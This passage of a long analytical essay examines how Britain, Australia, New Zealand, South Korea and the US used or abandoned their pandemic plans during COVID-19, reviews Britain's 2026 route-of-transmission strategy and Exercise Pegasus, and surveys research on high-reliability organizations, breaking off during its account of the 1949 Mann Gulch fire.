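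The break may have been more gradual than she suggests. On March 12, 2020, the government stopped tracing contacts in the community and reserved most tests for hospital patients, which is roughly what the strategy prescribed once cases had no known source. It did not issue the stay-at-home order until 11 days later, so Britain still seems to have been following the old plan's approach for part of that spring.

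A check on the plan's assumptions might have made the change quicker and more orderly. The strategy's triggers for moving from one phase to the next were based on how far the virus had spread and how busy services were, so none would have shown that the virus was easier to contain than the planners thought. The strategy could have included, for example, a check on whether any other country had brought its outbreak under control by tracing and isolating people.

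A government that corrected only its forecast could write a coronavirus plan that was as vague as the influenza plan, went as long without being properly tested and left ministers with as little to fall back on. The Department of Health's influenza strategy remained in force until a broader one replaced it in March 2026.

### The defense of the planners

Several witnesses argued that nobody could have written the plan Hallett wanted. Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, said that different risks demand different economic responses and that the department lacked the resources to prepare detailed plans for all of them. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western treasury had planned for an entire population to stay at home for months. He said nobody had thought such a policy possible until China adopted it in 2020.

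Hallett answers that she expected only a list of scenarios and the main economic options for each, not a prescriptive plan. Osborne's point is fair about months-long lockdowns. But in February 2017, shortly after he left office, the ministerial committee discussed keeping non-essential workers at home, so the general idea did not come from China.

Before the pandemic, foreign experts largely shared British experts' confidence that the country was ready. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international ranking of preparedness, put the UK second overall and first for its ability to respond rapidly to an epidemic. Woolhouse called the index a very poor indicator of how countries fared in the pandemic.

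Some of the preparation for influenza helped against COVID-19. By January 2020 the readiness board had completed a draft emergency bill and some of its work on managing large numbers of deaths. The draft was probably the starting point for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in less than a week that March. The department had also paid about £3.8 million over a decade for nine "hibernated" research projects, which scientists design in advance and start when an outbreak begins. The chief medical officer, Christopher Whitty, said that Britain emphasized research more in the early stages than most comparable countries, although its much-admired survey of infections had to start from scratch.

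These successes came from measures that work for almost any new disease, such as a law that lets officials register deaths more quickly or a research protocol that already has ethical approval. Some preparations that had nothing to do with disease also helped. The former minister Oliver Dowden said that Operation Yellowhammer, which had halted much of the work on influenza, had made the UK "match fit" for the pandemic, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to other work. The government had also built up medicine stockpiles and learned more about supply chains.

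Wormald said that his department had been "overreliant on plans, period", and that it now thought more about flexible capabilities it could combine to suit the disease. Vallance said that it was impossible to have a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that some general capabilities are important in all of them.

Hallett agrees about capabilities but also wants more planning. She recommends a single national strategy for civil emergencies, with sections for each type and a wide range of scenarios. The four governments would reassess the strategy at least every three years. The two positions are similar in practice, because officials who want flexible capabilities still have to decide which ones to pay for. Few people would build a mass testing system without first imagining a disease that required it.

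### Improvised decisions in early 2020

The inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, covers ministers' decisions after the virus appeared. Hallett summarizes the response as "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025).

The delay began when the four governments failed to see how bad the situation was. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* statement, Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month". All four governments knew that, in the worst case, the virus might infect up to 80 percent of the population. It also became clear that the test and trace system could not cope with a pandemic. Yet they did not take the steps that might have made a lockdown less likely.

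Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports the inquiry's finding that "misleading assurances" from the health department, and a widespread belief that the UK was well prepared, made matters worse. By the time ministers first considered a compulsory lockdown, it was already unavoidable. This supports the critics who think that plans make people slow to notice when a crisis differs from the one they planned for. The influenza strategy seems to have delayed improvisation even though ministers ultimately did not follow it.

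According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, Hallett rejects the criticism that the four governments should not have imposed the lockdown of March 23, 2020. She concludes that without this improvised measure, the growth in infections would have led to an unacceptable loss of life, but that it came too late. If infections double twice a week, a delay of one week quadruples them. Modeling suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 in the first wave, up to July 1.

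None of the four governments had a strategy for when or how to leave the lockdown when they entered it. People improvising under pressure can easily neglect to decide when to stop, because the end seems far off. Planners could have thought about this years earlier. The conditions for reopening schools or shops depend partly on the disease, but a country's preferred order for reopening them depends much less on it.

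The government has broadly accepted that there were failures. In its reply to the second report, the UK Government (2026) called the pandemic the greatest challenge to Britain's system of government in a generation and wrote about learning from mistakes, failures and successes.

### The limits of an inquiry

A public inquiry is good at establishing who knew what, and when. For its first report, the COVID-19 inquiry used legal powers that academic researchers lack. It obtained more than 200 witness statements, heard from 68 witnesses and disclosed more than 18,000 documents to the groups taking part. Some of what it uncovered was new even to people in the emergency system. For example, the association that represents local councils first learned of Exercise Alice through the inquiry's work, in the autumn of 2022.

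It is much harder for an inquiry to show what a different plan would have achieved. Hallett believes that a testing and tracing system would clearly have been worth the money, given that the pandemic cost the government more than £376 billion by one estimate. That is probably true, but nobody can rerun 2020 with the system in place to check. The estimate of 23,000 deaths doesn't show what a better plan would have achieved either, because it comes from a model and concerns an earlier lockdown.

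Some of the criticisms depend less on hindsight than others, because people made them long before 2020. In 2003 the virologist Philip Mortimer wrote that Britain needed more laboratory capacity, contact tracers and isolation beds, and warned against "quick fixes" each time a new threat appeared. Exercise Shipshape, held that year, also drew attention to contact tracing and quarantine, as did Exercise Alice in 2016. It is therefore reasonable to blame governments for lacking a tracing system, but less so for having no detailed policy on national lockdowns, which hardly anyone was asking for.

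Many witnesses also had reputations to protect. Ten of them, including former ministers and senior officials, blamed at least some of the failure on groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think alike, an explanation that spreads responsibility widely. Claas Kirchhelle, an expert witness on the history of public health, rejected it and pointed out that the weaknesses had been well known. In his account, officials had received the warnings but had not acted on them.

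When the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published her second report, Hallett acknowledged that ministers were under extreme pressure and often had no right answer or good outcome available. Planners also faced hard choices, because they had to divide limited money and staff among threats that might never arrive. The Cabinet Office alone had dealt with at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that forced it to set other work aside. An inquiry examines only the threat that did arrive. If officials had concentrated on coronaviruses and a severe influenza had come in 2020, Hallett might have had to ask why they had made that choice.

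## How other countries' pandemic plans fared, and what replaced them

New Zealand and Australia, like Britain, had planned for an influenza pandemic, but they fared better against COVID-19. The disease has caused or contributed to about 5,500 deaths in New Zealand, according to *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the second report of the NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned. Relative to population, that is a little over a third of the British toll. Both countries kept the virus largely out for most of the first two years.

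### Australia adapts its plan

The Australian government began with existing documents, including a 2019 plan for pandemic influenza. It activated a version of the plan adapted for the new coronavirus on February 27, 2020, nine days after declaring COVID-19 an incident of national significance. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary Report*, which presents an independent panel's findings, describes this response as rapid.

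The adapted plan did not cover the measures that mattered most. Australian planners had ruled out closing schools, closing the borders and supervising people in quarantine because they thought the public was unlikely to tolerate them, but governments used all three early in the pandemic. No plan had included closing the international borders, which witnesses repeatedly told the panel was the most important decision of the response.

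British planners had rejected border closures because of modeling about how influenza spreads. The Australians had rejected them because of a forecast about people, so replacing influenza with a coronavirus in the plan would not have corrected that forecast. The panel concluded that planners should cover every possible response, even those that are hard to imagine using in normal times.

Ministers adopted the measures anyway, but because they had been ruled out, nobody had worked out how to run them. Australians stranded overseas, and people in Australia who needed to travel, had to apply for exemptions through a system that officials devised on the spot. The system was slow, and few requests were granted. People told the panel that "the plane was being built while it was flying", which left little time to think ahead.

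Some of the weaknesses were known before the pandemic. In 2018 the government tested how other departments would support the health department in a national crisis, and found that a near-existential crisis would push the arrangements "beyond their limits". Nobody told the responsible minister about this until the pandemic had started. The last full test of the communicable disease arrangements to involve several levels of government was in 2008.

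The panel wants a general framework to which planners can add modules for particular kinds of infection. It recommends exercises that vary how long the crisis lasts and whether tests, treatments and vaccines exist. It also wants agreed triggers for relaxing measures as well as for tightening them. Australia's leaders did not agree on a roadmap for reopening until July 2021, and the panel heard that it lacked detail. The panel also warns that governments cannot build capacity fast enough once a crisis has begun, which limits what even a very adaptable plan can achieve.

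### New Zealand abandons its plan, then needs another

New Zealand's influenza plan was more useful to officials than Britain's because it prepared them to try containment first. Its first three phases after planning were "Keep it out", "Stamp it out" and "Manage it", and it included guidance on border measures, testing, contact tracing and quarantine. The planners thought the approach could reasonably apply to other respiratory pandemics. *The End of the Elimination Strategy* classes the plan as one of mitigation, meaning that it aimed to reduce the harm from a spreading virus. That is probably a fair description of where the planners expected to end up if containment failed.

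New Zealand officials followed their pandemic plan for about a month. By late January 2020 they had set up a public health response at the border and told local health units to prepare for contact tracing. But in February, senior officials realized that the plan would not be enough and that the Ministry of Health was too small to run the whole response. The Office of the Auditor-General's review, *Co-ordination of the all-of-government response to the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020*, attributes these problems to poor preparation as well as the unfamiliar virus. Many public servants did not know the plan, and those who consulted it often could not tell how to carry it out. The ministry had not substantively updated it since 2010, even though it led a national pandemic exercise in 2017 and 2018 partly to help develop the plan.

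In early March, New Zealand officials began running simulation exercises to find gaps in their arrangements. Modeling showed that hospitals would not cope if the virus spread through the community. In mid-March the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced a change from "flattening the curve", which tolerated some spread, to "going hard and early". The country went into lockdown on March 25, 26 days after its first confirmed case. The ministry drafted its elimination strategy, which aimed to reduce cases to zero, in early April and published it in May, more than a month after the government began carrying it out.

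The government largely improvised the chain of authority too. Under the plan, the Ministry of Health was supposed to coordinate the entire government. Instead, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet created a new leadership group called the Quin. The national crisis center, normally in a parliamentary basement, was split between two other sites, one of which had up to 28 streams of work, some taken from the influenza plan and others invented. The Office of the Auditor-General judged the arrangements largely effective but confusing, and cited a review in which agencies found the system "complicated to the point where they could not draw it".

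Haste also led to a legal mistake, which shows that powers granted in advance are of little use if officials do not know how to use them. A court later ruled that the first nine days of the lockdown had been justified but unlawful, because officials had not issued the order that would have made it enforceable. The Office of the Auditor-General explains that they already had the power to issue one.

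New Zealand's quarantine system was perhaps the most impressive improvisation. Within months, officials were running 32 facilities, mostly in hotels, and about 230,000 people arriving from abroad had stayed in them by mid-2022. But travelers compared the booking system to a "cruel lottery", and it often failed people with urgent reasons to come home. The Spinoff's *Covid-19 Royal Commission releases first report* (2024) summarizes these findings from the first phase of the country's inquiry.

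Elimination worked so well in New Zealand that it became the new plan. The country had almost no community spread between June 2020 and August 2021, but the commissioners found that its leaders had not used that time to decide what to do if the virus changed. When the faster-spreading Delta variant reached Auckland in August 2021, elimination failed there and the government had no "plan b". Chris Hipkins, the minister in charge of the response at the time, agreed with the criticism and told the inquiry that everyone had been focused on "right now".

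The influenza plan had failed because of the same kind of mismatch, but this plan was a year old and officials had designed it for Covid-19. An assumption check might have helped. In 2020, for example, officials could have agreed to prepare a different strategy as soon as any country with good contact tracing lost control of a new variant. The inquiry's second report also found that the government had been too slow to adapt to later variants, although New Zealand had done well overall. The commissioners wrote that more robust strategies "should have been in preparation much earlier" (quoted by the public broadcaster RNZ, 2026).

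### South Korea and the United States

South Korea had prepared for something much closer to COVID-19. After the MERS outbreak of 2015, in which 186 people fell ill, it changed the law to let regulators quickly approve new diagnostic tests in an emergency, and it expanded the powers of contact tracers. In December 2019, disease control officials held a tabletop exercise in which they talked through their response to a hypothetical family who returned from China with pneumonia caused by an unknown coronavirus. Regulators approved the first commercial COVID-19 test on February 4, 2020, when the country had confirmed fewer than 20 cases.

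Even so, the plan did not cover everything. When a large outbreak filled Daegu's hospitals later that month, doctors opened drive-through test sites, and officials used dormitories and training centers to isolate patients with mild symptoms.

In the United States, National Security Council staff wrote a 69-page playbook in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It listed questions and decisions for each stage of an outbreak and named coronaviruses among the possible threats. The next administration considered it replaced by newer policies.

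Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion. In its scenario, travelers brought a new influenza virus from China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. The October 2019 draft report described confusion about which federal agency was in charge, as well as shortages of money and medical supplies.

Officials had only a few months to act on that report before the pandemic began. More than a million Americans eventually died of COVID-19. The exercise had used a different virus, but the problems it exposed would have arisen with either one, and they remained unsolved even though they were known.

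### Fit, capacity and geography

South Korea's early success could have come from a plan that suited the virus, from the laboratories and contact tracers it had built up since 2015, or from geography, since its only land border is closed. Each of these would be expected to help, so the South Korean case alone cannot show which mattered most, though comparing it with the other countries helps a little.

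New Zealand got a good result without a coronavirus plan, while the United States did not, even though its playbook named coronaviruses. These cases don't rule out that a plan helps more when it fits the threat better, because New Zealand had other advantages. *The End of the Elimination Strategy* points out that the country is remote and thinly populated, and that the virus arrived late, which gave officials time to watch what happened elsewhere. New Zealand confirmed its first case four weeks after England did.

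Britain is also an island, but a much busier one, and the virus had probably entered it many times before anyone considered closing the border. But Britain also waited 52 days after England's first confirmed cases to lock down, twice as long as New Zealand waited, and it could have used those weeks whatever its location.

The difference between influenza and the coronavirus may also matter less than the phrase "wrong pandemic" implies. *Impact of the COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions on influenza* found that New Zealand's lockdown and border closure produced an unprecedented fall in influenza as well as COVID-19 in 2020. Official guidance at the time did not recommend such strict measures against pandemic influenza, but the study concludes that governments should consider them.

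Simple arithmetic makes this result less surprising. *The End of the Elimination Strategy* gives a reproductive number, the average number of people each patient infects, of about 1.5 for influenza and 2.4 for the original coronavirus. An outbreak shrinks when this number falls below 1. In the simplest model, getting there requires preventing a third of infections for influenza but 58 percent for the coronavirus, so restricting contact should work better against influenza. But contact tracers would have much less time to find people before they infected others, because influenza's incubation period is only one or two days, compared with about five for the early coronavirus.

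The British planners were therefore probably right that tracing would struggle against influenza, but wrong to infer that nothing could stop it. This evidence is limited because New Zealand kept out seasonal influenza, to which many people have some immunity, and a pandemic strain would spread more easily. The closed border also helped keep influenza out, and a country with busy land borders could not copy that measure.

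Capacity is the hardest of the three to separate from the others, because countries tend to build it for the disease they last suffered. South Korea's tests and tracers would have been useful against many diseases besides MERS, but it might not have paid for them without MERS. New Zealand managed with fewer tracers partly because it had so few cases. The countries are few and differ in many ways, so the comparison suggests only that expecting a particular virus did less damage than ruling out a whole class of responses or failing to prepare for it. Australian ministers reversed such a decision within weeks, but the lack of preparation still harmed people waiting for exemptions.

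### Planning by route of transmission

In 2023 the World Health Organization (WHO) launched *Preparedness and Resilience for Emerging Threats (PRET)*, an initiative that asks governments to plan for groups of diseases that spread the same way, for example through air, food or insects, instead of for single diseases. WHO reasons that the diseases in each group call for many of the same systems and tools. A country that can supply masks and improve ventilation can use both against influenza, a coronavirus or a new respiratory virus.

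WHO's *Preparedness and Resilience for Emerging Threats Module 1*, the first PRET guide, covers respiratory diseases. It distinguishes the parts of a plan that apply to any pathogen from those that depend on a specific one, and includes triggers for scaling a response up and down. WHO intended later guides to cover other groups of pathogens, such as viruses carried by insects and ticks, according to a notice reproduced in MEDBOX's *Pandemic planning*.

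Britain has adopted the same approach. On March 25, 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care replaced the 2011 influenza strategy with the broader *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, which commits the government to preparing for diseases that spread by five main routes: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual contact, touch, and carriers such as mosquitoes. The government also promises contact tracing that can expand and, if necessary, tests for the whole population, both of which Britain lacked in 2020.

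The new worst case, 840,000 deaths, is almost the same as the old one. But the department now describes it as the result of an unmitigated respiratory pandemic, and much of the strategy is about preventing that outcome. Officials are to prepare a catalog of measures, from better ventilation to stay-at-home advice, with the likely benefits and costs of each. If completed, the catalog would answer Hallett's complaint that nobody had worked out which responses would be proportionate to which threats.

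The document is not itself a response plan, and DHSC makes this clear. It does not assign operational roles or explain how the government would respond. Those details belong in other documents, several of which were unfinished when the strategy came out:

- The Cabinet Office had written an internal guide to decision-making in central government in 2025, and intended to revise it.
- DHSC had a response plan for respiratory pandemics, which officials had tested in draft, and planned to adapt it to the other four routes during 2026.
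- A draft "All Pandemic Hazards Bill", from which ministers could select the powers they needed for a particular disease, was due by March 2027.

The draft influenza bill, which DHSC confirms was the basis for the Coronavirus Act, had not contained all the powers ministers needed.

The FPH (2026), the UK's professional body for public health, called the strategy an important step forward but asked for clearer governance and lasting workforce support. The government has allocated about £1 billion to health protection for the current spending period. Later funding depends on future spending reviews, and the readiness board's work before 2020 shows how easily other priorities can displace preparation.

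### Exercise Pegasus

Britain tested some of these arrangements in Exercise Pegasus. The exercise involved thousands of participants from all four nations and took place on September 18, October 9 and October 30, 2025, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). The three days covered the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit the harm once it had spread. Unlike Cygnus, Pegasus let participants practice containment.

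The organizers wanted a disease unlike those of previous pandemics, so they invented a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness, but some can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis. They also suited a test of plans based on routes of transmission, because many spread through both feces and respiratory droplets, so participants could not rely on measures against only one route.

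Marsh told the board of NHS England in *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* that the response plan was still in development when officials were arranging the exercise. Officials could therefore correct the draft afterward, but Pegasus did not test the finished plan.

DHSC has published only early findings. Participants needed to be clearer about who made which decisions, particularly at the local level, and which workers should receive protective equipment first. Officials also needed to know more about which protective measures suit which routes of transmission. Most of these are what Dynes and his colleagues would have called common demands. An influenza exercise could have revealed the confusion over authority just as well, and Crimson Contagion had revealed similar confusion in the United States six years earlier.

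Ministers scheduled a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer of 2026 and promised a full report that winter, according to a House of Lords answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). Until the report appears, outsiders cannot judge how well the participants coped with the unfamiliar disease.

### A wider forecast

Grouping diseases by route of transmission makes a plan less dependent on guessing the next pathogen, because there are many possible pathogens but only a few routes. The route also determines much of what responders have to do. For example, they might distribute masks for a disease spread by coughing, but drain standing water for one spread by mosquitoes. In the worm model, a plan for a route has a higher chance p of suiting the threat that arrives than a plan for one virus.

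Responders then have to identify the route during the crisis, and they can get it wrong. In early 2020, health authorities put great emphasis on washing hands and cleaning surfaces, and many were slow to accept how much COVID-19 spread through the air. DHSC acknowledges that a disease may also spread by several routes at once. Five routes allow 31 combinations. Most would need the same measures as simpler cases, but responders would still have to decide which measures should get scarce staff and money.

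A more serious problem is that diseases transmitted by the same route can need different responses. Influenza and COVID-19 are both respiratory. British planners had assumed containment was hopeless mainly because influenza spreads quickly, and a strategy organized by route could have repeated that assumption for respiratory diseases as a group.

SARS and COVID-19 are both respiratory diseases caused by related coronaviruses. But SARS patients were most infectious after they became seriously ill, so hospitals could stop most transmission by isolating them. People with COVID-19 often infected others before they felt sick. A plan that relied on finding patients by their symptoms would have worked against SARS but failed against COVID-19.

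Planners could deal with this by varying other features within each route, such as the incubation period, the share of infections that come from people without symptoms, and the age groups most at risk. The Australian panel's proposal partly does this, because its modules would depend on who is most affected as well as on the route. Triggers for escalation, like those in the WHO guide, can show that an outbreak has grown without showing that officials have misunderstood how it spreads, so they are not a substitute.

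Planners who group diseases by route of transmission therefore still have to forecast, though less narrowly, because they must decide which route to prepare for first. DHSC began with respiratory diseases, which it considers the most likely cause of another pandemic. That is a sensible choice, but if a mosquito-borne pandemic had reached Britain in the spring of 2026, officials would have had to adapt a respiratory plan, and the government's only completed evidence review of protective measures would have been about respiratory disease.

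## Field studies of high-reliability organizations

The crew of an aircraft carrier risks a disaster every time a plane lands, whereas a health ministry may use its pandemic plan once in a generation. Carriers have few serious accidents for such dangerous work, and researchers call organizations with this kind of record high-reliability organizations. Researchers have studied them for about 40 years, partly to learn when experienced people follow procedures and when they depart from them.

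### How the researchers worked

Field research on high-reliability organizations began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley. Karlene Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin started it and that Karl Weick soon joined them. They first studied the federal air traffic control system, Pacific Gas and Electric's power operations, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers in peacetime, and later added Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, describes much of the work as ethnographic, meaning that the researchers watched people at work and interviewed them alone and in groups. This method can reveal departures from procedure that never reach an accident report because nothing went wrong.

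The group chose its sites for their good records and never meant to test a large sample. The studies therefore can't show that the habits researchers saw on a carrier made it safe, since a carrier with many accidents might have the same habits. In her own fieldwork, Bourrier compared four nuclear plants. Workers at some plants often adjusted procedures informally, while those at others seldom did, and she attributes the difference to how each plant was organized. But her comparison doesn't show whether these adjustments make a plant safer.

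The sociologist Charles Perrow, the group's best-known critic, suspected the researchers of "going native" and losing their objectivity. He and the political scientist Scott Sagan relied on documents, many written after something had gone wrong, so their own evidence is skewed toward failures. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both camps, in part for confusing reliability with safety. For example, a maintenance team could reliably return every aircraft to service on time by using a shortcut that eventually causes a crash.

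### Who decides as the tempo rises

In a 1991 article, *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, La Porte and Paula Consolini described how authority shifts with the pace of work. On a quiet day aboard an aircraft carrier, officers give orders according to rank and people follow standard procedures. When planes are taking off and landing about a minute apart, senior officers defer to whoever knows most about the problem at hand, even specialists far below them in rank. Similarly, as air traffic builds, controllers gather around their busiest colleague to watch for conflicts, and supervisors make suggestions instead of giving orders.

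These organizations also have an emergency mode, for dangers such as a fire on the flight deck, and it is their most scripted. People take up assigned duties and carry out responses they have rehearsed many times. Authority therefore loosens when people are busy but tightens again in an emergency they have rehearsed for.

In a 1987 study of aircraft carriers, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking anyone, and that the Navy does not punish a sailor who turns out to be wrong. This pre-authorization is well designed because it covers a single action that officers can easily reverse, and because it depends on what the sailor sees, not on a forecast of what will go wrong.

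Researchers disagree about how much of this work follows written rules. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that some of the safest dangerous work happens without any procedures. In support, *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) quotes the 1987 study's remark that "the ship in operation is the only reliable manual". But the passage is about introducing heavier, more capable aircraft, and La Porte and Consolini found that standard procedures governed the quiet days. The carriers seem to have had plenty of written rules, but no written account of how to fit in new equipment.

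A carrier's crew also gets daily practice in real operations. Deck fires, broken arresting cables and planes low on fuel have all happened before, and the Navy has a drill for each. The Berkeley studies therefore offer good evidence about how people switch between familiar ways of working, but much less about how they respond to dangers that nobody has planned for.

Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no organization can meet the demands of some technologies. In a nuclear plant, parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, so the operators nearest the trouble need freedom to work out what is happening. But one failure can lead to the next within minutes, so everyone has to carry out central instructions immediately. Perrow thought an organization could not be both decentralized and centralized.

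The carrier studies suggest that an organization can at least alternate between the two. Weick added in 1987 that training can give everyone the same assumptions, so that leaders can safely leave decisions to people on the spot. Neither answer fully meets Perrow's point, because alternating doesn't help when both are needed at once, and shared assumptions help only while they are true. Still, Bourrier notes that Perrow applied his theory to very few accidents, so most organizations may never need both at once.

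### Five habits, and some nuclear near misses

In 1999, Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld shifted their focus from structure to attention. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability* says their article describes what people in effective organizations do. They named five habits, which Weick illustrated in a 2003 Harvard Business Review interview, Coutu's *Sense and Reliability*.

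The first habit is preoccupation with failure. Control room operators treat a small oddity, such as an unexpected response from an automatic system, as a possible sign of a larger problem. *Organizing for Reliable Work* calls this a chronic worry that errors are already part of the day's work. The second habit is reluctance to simplify. Before nuclear workers shut down an air supply system, they check the actual pipes for valves that someone may have added since the blueprints were drawn. The third, sensitivity to operations, means paying attention to the front line, as the best wildfire commanders do when they listen to their crews. The fourth, commitment to resilience, means catching errors while they are small and recovering from them. The 1999 article called the fifth habit underspecification of structures, and later versions call it deference to expertise. It involves the same movement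 of authority that La Porte and Consolini saw.

These habits should help people notice a misfit early, and so shorten a false start like the one in the worm model.

Weick thinks plans work against this kind of alertness. He told Coutu that most plans are too specific, and that the detail leads people to believe the plan covers everything. He described operators at a nuclear plant who had trained in an exact copy of their control room. When something went wrong in the real one, they sat searching their memories for the matching drill while the reactor got hotter. He thought a few guidelines would have served them better. This is an anecdote about an unnamed plant, and simulator experiments can test the point better.

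Weick's favorite story about plans is weaker evidence still. In the same interview, he described Hungarian soldiers lost in the Alps who found a map, walked to safety and then discovered that the map showed the Pyrenees. He concludes that almost any plan will do when people are confused, because it gets them moving. If so, even a plan for the wrong threat would help. But Thomas Basbøll, then at Copenhagen Business School, has traced Weick's version to a poem by Miroslav Holub, as he mentions in *Cold Missouri Waters* (2009). A poem is not evidence that a wrong map usually helps, and following one could lead people off a cliff.

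In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined whether such habits survive in an organization with strong reasons to be careful. He searched the records of the US nuclear forces and found a long series of near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they believed war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

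The pilots at Volk Field followed their procedure correctly, and improvisation prevented the possible consequences. The case also weakens the assumption that more safeguards always mean more safety, because the false order came from the alarm system. Sagan also found that officials often played down such incidents instead of learning from them, the opposite of a preoccupation with failure.

Sagan's critics can answer that no accidental nuclear war followed, so the safeguards as a whole worked. Weick, citing Sagan, acknowledges in *South Canyon Revisited* that a near miss can support either view. It shows both how close a disaster came and that someone avoided it. Weick recommends drawing both conclusions, because people who see only safety in a near miss will investigate less.

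### Fixed roles at fires and protocols in trauma care

In their 2001 article, *The Incident Command System*, Gregory Bigley and Roberts used fieldwork at a large California fire department to study how a rigid structure can leave room for improvisation. The system uses the same set of roles in every emergency, with one commander and sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance. The first officer to arrive takes command, and the commander fills the other roles only as the incident grows. The same basic arrangement can serve a kitchen fire that needs a single officer or a wildfire that needs hundreds of people.

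During a fire, commanders can change the command structure by adding roles and moving people between them, and a specialist may make decisions for a while without a change in rank. If an approach fails, the commander can reset the system by pulling crews back, accounting for everyone and starting again with a different approach. Resetting is probably the most useful of these mechanisms when a crisis differs from the plan, because firefighters who have practiced giving up on an attack have to improvise only the new tactic, not the retreat. British ministers had no similar practiced way to drop the influenza strategy in 2020.

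Bigley and Roberts call what crews may do within this structure "constrained improvisation". Firefighters could use tools for unintended purposes, adapt their routines and sometimes break a standard procedure, if they served the commander's aims and did not endanger others. The limits matter because crews at a fire affect one another; for example, a crew that cuts a hole in a roof to release smoke can draw flames toward colleagues inside. Working without the commander's knowledge is dangerous for the same reason, as the World Trade Center response may have shown.

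The department was capable and fought mostly familiar kinds of fire, and the study did not compare its results with those of a department organized differently. The study shows that a department can keep roles fixed while changing tactics, but not how much safer this makes people.

Samer Faraj and Yan Xiao studied a hospital trauma center, where teams have very little time, for their 2006 article *Coordination in Fast-Response Organizations*. With most patients, the staff relied on protocols that specified what to do and in what order, such as securing the airway before treating a broken leg. The protocols also let surgeons, anesthesiologists and nurses who hardly knew each other work together immediately, because everyone could predict what the others would do next.

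Staff behaved differently when a patient did not respond as expected. They argued openly about the diagnosis, worked out together what was happening and stepped into one another's tasks. Sometimes they broke the protocol, because the treatment was failing and not because they generally preferred to use their own judgment.

The protocol helped them notice the failure. If a treatment should raise a patient's blood pressure within minutes and the pressure keeps falling, the team knows it has misunderstood something about the patient. People with no protocol would have a vaguer idea of what to expect, so they might take longer to notice the problem. An assumption check looks for such mismatches deliberately. But a patient's response is visible within minutes, whereas the effects of a lockdown take weeks to appear. Faraj and Xiao also did not measure whether patients did better when the staff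 broke a protocol, so their study is better evidence of when experts depart from the plan than of whether they are right to do so.

### The Mann Gulch fire

Aircraft carriers and trauma centers constantly rehearse or repeat their emergencies, but the most influential case in this literature concerns a small crew at the Mann Gulch fire that met something its members had never seen. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) takes its facts from a single book, Norman Maclean's *Young Men and Fire* (1992). Rothermel, who had helped Maclean with the mathematics, published his own reconstruction, *Mann Gulch Fire* (1993), for the US Forest Service.

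On August 5, 1949, a fire was burning on a ridge above Mann Gulch, a small valley that opens onto the Missouri River in Montana. The temperature in nearby Helena reached 97°F. Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute to remote fires, landed at about 4 p.m. Their only radio broke when its parachute failed to open. The spotters on the plane expected a "ten o'clock fire", smokejumpers' term for one they would control by ten the next morning. Robert Sallee, who survived, later said he had thought the fire didn't look bad.

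The foreman, Wagner Dodge, went to investigate a shout and found James Harrison, a fire guard who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours. Dodge feared the thick forest there could be a death trap. He sent the crew across to the north side of the gulch and down toward the river under his second in command, William Hellman. Dodge ate a quick meal with Harrison and caught up with the crew at about 5:40. Five minutes later he saw that fire had crossed the gulch and was blocking their way, less than 200 yards ahead.

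Dodge turned the men around and led them at an angle up the slope. The trees soon thinned into tall, dry grass, where fire travels much faster. At about 5:53 he told them to drop their heavy tools. Two minutes later, with the flames some 50 yards behind, he stopped and set fire to the grass in front of him. He intended to burn off a patch and lie down in it, where the main fire would have no fuel. He called to the others to join him. Someone, reportedly Hellman, said, "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here," and they all ran on.

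| Part of the retreat | Crew's speed, feet per minute | Fire's speed, feet per minute |
|---|---|---|
| From the turn to dropping the tools | 170 | 170 to 280 |
| From there to the escape fire | 360 | 360 to 610 |
| Beyond the escape fire | about 400 | 600 to 750 |

Rothermel estimated these speeds by combining survivors' testimony, weather records and measured distances with models of how fire spreads. He warned that nobody can verify the estimates.

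The main fire reached Dodge's burned patch about 30 seconds after he lit it. It caught the slowest men at about 5:56, when Harrison's watch stopped, and the four fastest roughly a minute later. Thirteen men died, including Hellman, who got over the ridge badly burned and lived until the next day. Sallee and Walter Rumsey climbed through a crevice in the rock wall along the ridge and survived. Dodge lay face down in the ashes and was unhurt, though he said the wind lifted him off the ground three times.

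### Weick's explanation and its critics

Weick argues that the crew's organization and its understanding of the fire broke down together, each making the other worse. The men expected a ten o'clock fire and rationalized what they saw to fit that expectation. Dodge and Harrison had stopped to eat, and one jumper, David Navon, was taking photographs, so the men assumed the fire wasn't serious. Meanwhile the line of men had stretched out, and Hellman, who usually brought up the rear and repeated orders, was leading it.

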